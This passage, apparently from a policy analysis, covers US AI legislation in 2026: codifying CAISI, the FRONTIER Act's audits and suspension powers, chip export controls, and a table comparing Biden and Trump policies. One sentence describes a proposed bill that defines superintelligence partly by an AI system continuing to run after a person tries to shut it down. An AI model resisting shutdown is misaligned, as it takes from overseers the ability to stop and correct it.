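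The administration seems willing to accept a law permanently establishing CAISI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 Kratsios called it an "important part of the larger AI agenda", though he wanted the centre to focus on standards. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Cantwell, who co-sponsored the Senate version, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would help them.

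A statute could protect the centre from sudden changes of name and purpose, but it would not necessarily change what the United States wants from other countries. Cantwell and Young's bill would have Washington form a coalition with allies on AI standards and exclude China unless it met certain trade conditions, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A House draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would similarly promote American standards among like-minded governments and counter adversaries' influence, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Both parties could therefore write much of the administration's international approach into law.

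They disagree more about developers' duties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give Commerce a clearer legal basis for acting in an emergency like the one it declared over Anthropic's models in June 2026, when it used export controls.

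Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models and to let states keep stricter laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. A stricter bill might please her party, but it would be harder to get the support of four Republican senators and Trump's signature.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. They would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists to oversee it. They define superintelligence by dangerous abilities, such as continuing to run after a person tries to shut the system down. Federal agencies now use nearly the same word for all AI, which could cause confusion at a hearing on the bill.

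Congress may restrict chip exports before its new members take office. In November 2026 lawmakers from both parties tried to add export controls to the annual defence bill, after reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues describe one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them over the internet. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

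Such a law would limit Trump's freedom to bargain with Beijing. Records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Without the law, Trump could still offer to revive the sales in return for concessions from Beijing.

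Congress has much less power over the administration's attitude to the UN. It can hold hearings and set funding, but it can't make the administration vote for a resolution or endorse a declaration. The attitude will therefore probably last until 2029, and the next president could drop it without asking Congress. Testing and chip controls look likely to last longer because leading members of both parties support them.

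### Words and practice under two presidents

Obernolte said that the government's testing centre had "many of the same functions" under Biden and Trump. The table compares the rest of their policies. The comparison is slightly unfair to Biden because he issued some of his most ambitious plans in his last three months in office and had no time to carry them out.

| Function | Biden: words | Biden: practice | Trump: words | Trump: practice |
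|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Find dangerous abilities and reduce the risks | Voluntary agreements with two developers, and leadership of the International Network | Focus on "demonstrable" national security risks | Voluntary agreements with five developers, little published on American models, and Britain coordinates the network |
| Standards | Make practices compatible across borders | NIST guidance and a first joint test with other institutes | Ensure American dominance | Industry-led work on AI agents, and support for a G7 reporting scheme |
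| UN work | Seek norms that every country can accept | Sponsored one resolution in 2024 and supported China's | Reject global governance of AI | Let a 2025 resolution pass, then voted against the UN panel's members |
| China talks | Seek safety principles with competitors too | One official meeting on AI, and a joint statement on nuclear weapons | Win the race, and later "joint guardrails" | AI discussions during trade talks, and an incident channel with no start date |
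| Export policy | Keep advanced chips where the risk of misuse is low | Tightened controls on China, and issued a worldwide licensing rule that never took full effect | Spread American technology to partners | Dropped the worldwide rule, approved some chip sales to China, then restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres |
| Domestic duties | Innovation needs safeguards | Ordered developers to report on very large models | Avoid burdensome regulation | Cancelled the reporting order, chose voluntary reviews and audits, and forced two models offline for 18 days |
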